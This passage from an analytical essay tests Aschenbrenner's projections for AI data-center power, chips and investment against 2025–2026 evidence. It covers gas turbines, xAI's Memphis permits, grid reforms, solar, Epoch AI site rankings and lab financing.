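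Emissions are harder to reduce. Burning gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so the trillion-dollar cluster would emit about 290 million tonnes a year with combined-cycle plants and 480 million with simple generators, roughly 6% and 10% of current US energy emissions. Turbines and engines also release nitrogen oxides, which form smog and are the main reason the machines need air permits.

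Announced plans for on-site power are far ahead of construction. MIT Technology Review reported these figures for American data centers in November 2026, from Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects:

| Status | On-site capacity |
|---|---|
| Planned | over 115 GW |
| Under construction | 15.8 GW |
| Operating | 4.9 GW |

SemiAnalysis expects much faster growth. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the market for on-site equipment would pass 50 GW a year by 2029. Their title also includes a question about more than 40 GW by 2028, which could mean a yearly rate or a running total. Even a running total of 40 GW would be demanding, because less than 21 GW is now operating or under construction. The 50 GW is what data centers might buy each year, and manufacturers would still have to make that much equipment.

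### xAI in Memphis

In 2024, xAI built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in four months. To avoid waiting for the grid, it rented 16 MW turbines that fit on ordinary trucks and brought in 34 truck-mounted generator units. Renting the turbines also avoided the queue at the factory. Tesla batteries smoothed out the sudden swings in power demand that training causes. By the end of 2025, xAI had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centers.

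County officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 of them from the air in spring 2025. In June, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, announced that it would sue under the Clean Air Act. In July, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

xAI chose land near the Mississippi border for its second Memphis site and put the power plant across the border. According to Pandey and colleagues, Tennessee could not issue a permit in time, and Mississippi let the company build a gigawatt-scale plant. In April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI, alleging that turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, were running without the required permits.

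This is good evidence for Aschenbrenner's view that determination can overcome slow permitting, but weaker evidence that the method could power his largest clusters. The 500 MW came partly from existing rental fleets, and 100 GW is 200 times as much. The speed also depended on running turbines before regulators had reviewed their pollution, so neighbors bore some of the harm.

### Rules, factories and labor

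| Step | Typical time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a large turbine | 3–4 years | factories |
| Getting a large transformer | 3–4 years | factories |
| Connecting to the grid | about 5 years | rules, and shortages of equipment |
| Getting an air permit for on-site power | a year or more | rules |
| Building a combined-cycle plant after delivery | about 2 years | labor and transport |

Several of these steps can overlap, so abolishing one does not always shorten the total time. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) allows 36 months for turbine delivery and 42 months for building a combined-cycle plant, and assumes that 30% of the building work has to wait for the turbine. The total is 36 + 0.3 × 42, or about 49 months. Abolishing air permits would save no time if the permit would have arrived before the turbine did. The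 36-month figure is also optimistic, since the paper cites waits of four to seven years for some turbine models.

Rules matter more for plants that serve the grid. Since 2020, developers in PJM, the grid region covering all or part of 13 states, including Pennsylvania, have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed connection agreements, mainly because of permit denials, supply delays and failed financing. Permitting caused 29% of the changes to project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply chains caused 23%. Aschenbrenner is right that rules are a major obstacle, but "entirely" is too strong because supply and financing problems also stop projects.

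Labor would become a bigger problem as the projects grew. More than 5,000 people were working on the 1.2 GW Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. Patel and Dean calculate that 100 GW would take 417,000 people at the same ratio. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, and they think high pay could attract enough of them for the next few years.

Federal policy has moved toward what Aschenbrenner wanted since he wrote. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to federal agencies on environmental reviews. In July, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and the power plants that serve them. But federal reviews were never the main obstacle for a gas plant on private land, because it usually gets its air permit from a state or local agency.

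In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers located at power plants. It has also opened a proceeding on faster connections for electricity users above 20 MW. In June 2026 it approved a PJM fast track that should cut the study of a new power plant to about ten months. These measures don't increase the supply of turbines, but they could keep a finished plant from sitting idle.

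Texas has combined faster connection with stricter conditions. A 2025 state law lets the grid operator, ERCOT, cut off large new users in an emergency. Under ERCOT rules that took effect in July 2026, a 1,000 MW data center with its own new generators can connect if it never draws more than, say, 100 MW from the grid. This kind of flexibility may be the most valuable reform available. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study which found that the existing grid could serve another 76 GW of data centers if those data centers cut their use for about 22 hours a year. That capacity is spread across the country in small amounts, so it would help AI companies in general far more than it would help a single 100 GW site.

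Local opposition has grown at the same time. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of data center projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Federal deregulation does little to help a project when the county refuses to rezone the land.

### Climate pledges

The climate pledges of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which Aschenbrenner named as an obstacle to gas, have turned out to be a weak one. Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but in 2025 it reported emissions 23% above their 2020 level. Google aimed for net zero by 2030, and in 2025 it reported emissions 51% above their 2019 level. The deadline has not yet passed, but both companies were moving away from their targets.

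Meta has gone further with gas, designing its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid and building its El Paso and Louisiana sites around dedicated gas plants. A 10 GW cluster on combined-cycle gas would emit about 29 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than twice what Google reported for its whole business in 2024. A company that built one would have to remove or offset nearly all of that to keep a pledge like Google's. In practice, companies are already taking the first of Aschenbrenner's two routes and are waiting for turbines.

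### Solar with batteries, and reactors

Solar farms need no turbines, and Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a solar farm with batteries can start powering an off-grid data center in 24 months. The electricity is expensive because the site needs enough panels and batteries to get through its longest cloudy spell. They model a data center in West Texas with 100,000 chips and a peak demand of 131 MW. Its solar power would cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour if the whole site ran on direct current, which panels produce and chips use, and 33 cents with conventional alternating current. Grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents.

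Speed can outweigh that difference. At a rental price of $2.40 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips bring in

$$100{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \times \$2.40 \approx \$2.1\ \text{billion a year}.$$

In the same model, saving 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour over the life of the site is worth $570 million, so a year's delay costs about as much as adding 23 cents to every kilowatt-hour. When Newkirk and colleagues count the computing lost to delays, solar with batteries is the cheapest option in 85% of the continental United States and the grid is cheapest almost everywhere else. If gas plants took three years instead of four, solar would be cheapest in about 55% of locations and gas in 35%, including the Appalachian Basin, where Aschenbrenner wanted to build.

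The comparison is probably biased toward solar. It covers large and small turbines but leaves out piston engines, which can arrive in 15 to 24 months. It also values every year of delay at the current rental price of an H100, although older chips usually lose value as better ones appear.

Solar is also hard to build at the size of Aschenbrenner's clusters. Patel and Dean estimate that a gigawatt of steady power needs 4 to 7 GW of panels, 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers. Austin Vernon, who helped Aschenbrenner with his gas estimates, thinks fixed panels could cut that to 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. By Patel and Dean's estimate, 100 GW would need about 3,100 square miles, more than the area of Delaware. American factories would take 20 to 35 years to make the 400 to 700 GW of panels at their 2025 output of 20 GW a year. Chinese factories could make them in five to eight months,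 but depending on China would fit poorly with Aschenbrenner's reasons for building in the United States. Congress also voted in July 2025 to end the main tax credits for new solar farms early.

Small reactors are even further from helping. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its first construction permit for GE Vernova's BWRX-300 in September 2026, for a site in Tennessee, according to GE Vernova's *NRC issues first U.S. construction permit for a BWRX-300 small modular reactor* (2026). Each reactor produces about 300 MW, so the trillion-dollar cluster would need more than 330 of them.

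## Are the clusters on schedule, and could chips or money stop them first?

Aschenbrenner projected a 2026 cluster of about 1 GW with a million H100-equivalents, costing tens of billions of dollars. Companies have built data centers of that size on time, despite the waits for turbines and grid connections.

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first. The computing hardware at that site, which Anthropic uses, can draw about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, the newer site of xAI (now called SpaceXAI), is second at 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene is third at 824 MW. These figures exclude cooling, for which Epoch AI usually adds 20% at Amazon's sites. That would bring New Carlisle to about 1.2 GW. The estimates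 are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle could still be a little under 1 GW.

The other two numbers also hold up. In June, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and in November Epoch still ranked the site first in the world for computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information.

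But Aschenbrenner was forecasting training clusters, and a data center can serve many jobs and customers at once. Three companies use Colossus 2, for example. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's entire fleet at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a training run on a million of them would have used more than half the fleet. In mid-2025 the largest known training jobs, at xAI and Meta, used roughly 100,000 chips and drew about 150 MW each, compared with the roughly 300 MW that his trend gives for that year.

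Total AI demand was closer to Aschenbrenner's projection. In mid-2025 it was 2.3% to 2.9% of US electricity, compared with the 3% his projection implies, though that includes 7 to 9 GW that companies had contracted for but not yet received. For 2026 he projected worldwide AI demand equal to 5% of US electricity, or about 24 GW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the actual figure in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand of around 31 GW.

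### Sites planned for 2028

Aschenbrenner projects that the next cluster will need 10 GW in 2028. Two announced projects are approaching that size. Meta plans 5 GW at Hyperion, its Louisiana site (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). OpenAI has leased about 8 GW of computing capacity at PORTS-Pike, a campus in southern Ohio that would draw about 10 GW in total (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares these plans with the capacity running now and the capacity expected by 2028.

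| Site | Operating, November 2026 (GW) | Expected by 2028 (GW) | Larger announced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | under 0.82 | 2.26 | |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1.04 | 1.93 | |
| OpenAI Stargate, New Mexico | under 0.82 | 1.75 | |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 0 | 1.63 | 5 GW |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 0.95 | 1.53 | |
| OpenAI PORTS-Pike, Ohio | 0 | 0.8 | 8 GW by 2032 |

The largest of these sites would draw about 3 GW in 2028, even with cooling, far short of Aschenbrenner's 10 GW. The Free Press Journal reported in August that the Ohio campus was the largest data center project announced to date. It would reach 10 GW four years later than he projected.

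The first 800 MW in Ohio can mostly use existing power lines, but the rest needs new power plants. SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing the campus, plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). At the 9.2 GW of gas generation in SB Energy's filings, the plant would cost about $3,600 per kilowatt, more than three times Aschenbrenner's estimate for gas plants.

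*Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of those filings, found little progress on the power supply. In early November, satellite images showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations. SB Energy described the gas plants as "not yet financed or constructed", and nobody had applied to build the pipeline. SoftBank had also taken a $3.7 billion charge to step back from reservations for power equipment, although SB Energy says it still has access to the turbines it needs.

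Other projects have had trouble too. The utility Entergy plans ten combined-cycle gas plants for Hyperion (IEEFA (2026), *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents*). One is already over budget, and Entergy still has to seek approval for seven (Hawkins (2026), *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*). In August, OpenAI had to delay a $20 billion data center near the Georgia coast (Skibell (2026), *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*).

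Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has started. Companies have gone from empty land to a working data center in under two years, so the count could miss a large site due in late 2028, though a 10 GW site on that schedule would need its turbines on order already. One of the bigger sites due in 2028 is OpenAI's in the United Arab Emirates, which Epoch AI projects will have 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of that year. It is in the Gulf, where Aschenbrenner least wanted such sites.

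### Why forecasts for 2030 are far below 100 GW

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, extrapolate the current growth in power used for training and expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 GW. They think American power construction can probably support runs of about 10 GW.

A modest difference in annual growth is enough to explain the gap. Aschenbrenner multiplies power by about 3.16 each year. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. From the same 10 MW in 2022, eight years of growth at the slower rate gives only

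$$10\ \text{MW} \times 2.3^8 \approx 8\ \text{GW}.$$

Computing power has grown faster than electricity use. The record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's trend. The difference between the two growth rates implies that the leading sites get about 40% more computing per watt each year. For example, Epoch AI expects Hyperion to run 3.7 million H100-equivalents on 1,632 MW, or about half a kilowatt each with cooling, while Aschenbrenner assumed a full kilowatt each through 2030.

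He expected such gains to be limited once designers had specialized chips for AI and reduced the precision of their arithmetic as far as possible. If a breakthrough came anyway, he thought developers would use the same power to do more computing. So far, developers have stayed close to his trend for computing while needing less power growth, which counts against his answer. This evidence isn't decisive, because the record would look the same if companies had wanted more power but couldn't get it.

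If both of Epoch AI's trends continued, the largest site in mid-2030 would have about 130 million H100-equivalents and draw about 26 GW. That is more computing than Aschenbrenner projected for the trillion-dollar cluster, with roughly a quarter of the power. The projection is above Bengio and colleagues' range partly because it is based on whole data centers, which are larger than the training jobs inside them. It is also a long extrapolation from little more than two years of data, and the sites now under construction for 2028 already fall below the trend.

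Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute seem to expect slower growth. Their median forecast, which Bengio and colleagues cite, is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Given Aschenbrenner's figure for US electricity production, that is an average of about 36 GW for all AI in the country, roughly a third of what he projected for one cluster.

### Training across several sites

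Developers could also link several sites instead of building one enormous one. During training, groups of chips work through different batches of data and then combine their results into a single update to the model. This exchange is quick over the short, fast cables inside a building, but between cities the signals take longer and the links carry less data, so developers have to combine results less often or leave chips waiting. Bengio and colleagues assume connections between data centers in different regions when they judge 10 GW feasible.

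OpenAI's sites in New Mexico, Abilene and Ohio, together with Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 5.6 GW of computing hardware in 2028, or nearly 7 GW with cooling. That is about two-thirds of Aschenbrenner's 10 GW cluster, and no single site would need much more than 3 GW. But OpenAI shares Fairwater with Microsoft and needs much of its capacity for inference, so one training run would be unlikely to get all of that power.

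Aschenbrenner suggested that the trillion-dollar cluster might require a national consortium. A consortium could have a 10 GW cluster by 2028 if it linked the five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks, which should have 9.1 GW of hardware by then, or about 11 GW with cooling. Linking sites seems to avoid the difficulty of delivering that much power to one place. But a 100 GW cluster would need about eighty sites the size of New Carlisle today, and linking them would not shorten the queue for turbines.

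### Chips

Aschenbrenner thinks chips will be easier to get than power because TSMC can make AI chips in place of phone processors. AI chips took up less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2024. He expected that share to reach about 25% in 2026 and 100% in 2028, and demand to reach four times TSMC's 2024 capacity by 2030.

His figures for a single cluster are plausible. TSMC's two newest processes were heading for about 250,000 wafers a month, and a wafer yields about 35 H100s, so a year's production would be

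$$250{,}000 \times 12 \times 35 = 105\ \text{million H100s}.$$

That would be enough chips for the trillion-dollar cluster if nobody else got any. A large new factory costs about $20 billion and makes 100,000 wafers a month, enough for 42 million H100s a year at the same yield. Two or three such factories could make the cluster's chips in a year, and building them would cost around 5% of the cluster's price. Aschenbrenner thinks supplying the whole industry would take dozens of factories and perhaps more than $1 trillion, including memory and packaging.

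Aschenbrenner expected the first shortages to be in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor. Both had little spare capacity in 2024, but he thought it would be fairly easy to add more. He worried more that TSMC would not try to expand capacity, because it expected AI demand to grow by "only" 50% a year.

Bengio and colleagues are also optimistic. They cite an estimate that chip production could support a 2030 training run with 100,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, ten times more than current growth requires. A single company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's AI chips, which makes it easier to gather enough chips for one run. But a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. One started now would open between late 2029 and late 2031, so the chips for a 2030 cluster would have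 to come mostly from factories already built or under construction.

Chip supply was still growing quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom, which helps make them, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters. One supplier's growth is weak evidence about memory supply, though. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects memory and advanced processors to limit AI by 2030 and thinks the United States can add 20 GW of power a year without much trouble, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of his views. The Ohio campus is a counterexample for now, because Nvidia has committed to supply it and it is still waiting for power plants. A memory shortage would also hurt smaller buyers first, because the richest companies could outbid them.

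### Investment, revenue and borrowing

AI investment is ahead of Aschenbrenner's schedule. He projected about $500 billion worldwide in 2026 and $1 trillion a year by 2027. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone had $413 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 and were on course for $600–700 billion in 2026. Some of that pays for things other than AI, but Epoch AI estimates that the industry as a whole already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI.

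Aschenbrenner also expected a company such as Google or Microsoft to reach an annual rate of $100 billion in AI revenue by about mid-2026. He suggested this could happen if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year. The specialist AI companies were well short of $100 billion in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annual rate had passed $25 billion by February and Anthropic's $47 billion by May. But Anthropic was at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its revenue was growing far faster than the doubling every six months that he assumed.

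In June, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then depend more on borrowing. Aschenbrenner expected this and predicted that a technology company would eventually sell several hundred billion dollars of bonds at once.

The AI labs have found lenders through smaller deals that their suppliers guarantee. In Anthropic's largest, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. That part pays 5.75% interest or less. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, ranks behind the rest for repayment and pays 8.5%. Investors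 also lent $15.2 billion for five data centers that Anthropic will use, with partial guarantees from Google.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, since Anthropic announced this expansion when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. The $4.5 billion loan is the best evidence for that view, because those lenders took the risk without Broadcom's help. But Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic buys more equipment, guaranteed most of the money. If demand for AI fell, the suppliers would lose sales just as the guarantees came due. The same risk exists in Ohio, where Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion and will supply the chips. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) predicted that the deal would revive fears of a "circular" AI bubble.

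AI shares fell sharply in November and December 2026, after Epoch AI's analysis came out. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling stock, though they do not cancel signed leases or loans. SB Energy is exposed to this because it reportedly hoped to go public as early as September but had still not set a share price by late November. Nvidia has agreed to buy another $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares when it goes public, but that commitment lapses in May 2027.

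Aschenbrenner's precedents for investment on this scale also show the risk to investors. British railway investment in the 1840s totalled about 40% of one year's GDP, and American telecom companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. Both booms built lasting networks, but investors lost heavily.

The cost per gigawatt is a more basic problem for the 100 GW cluster. Aschenbrenner's figures imply $50 billion per gigawatt for the GPT-4 cluster and only $10 billion for the 2030 cluster. He gets that fivefold drop by assuming that computing becomes much cheaper but no more energy-efficient. In practice, cost and energy efficiency have improved together, and Huang's upper estimate is still $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's Stargate program is slightly more expensive per gigawatt, at more than $400 billion for about 7 GW of planned capacity.

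At $50 billion per gigawatt, 100 GW would cost $5 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy 20 GW. The 26 GW site that Epoch AI's trends imply for 2030 would cost about $1.3 trillion. A company could therefore spend roughly what Aschenbrenner projected, and get the computing he projected, with far less than 100 GW.
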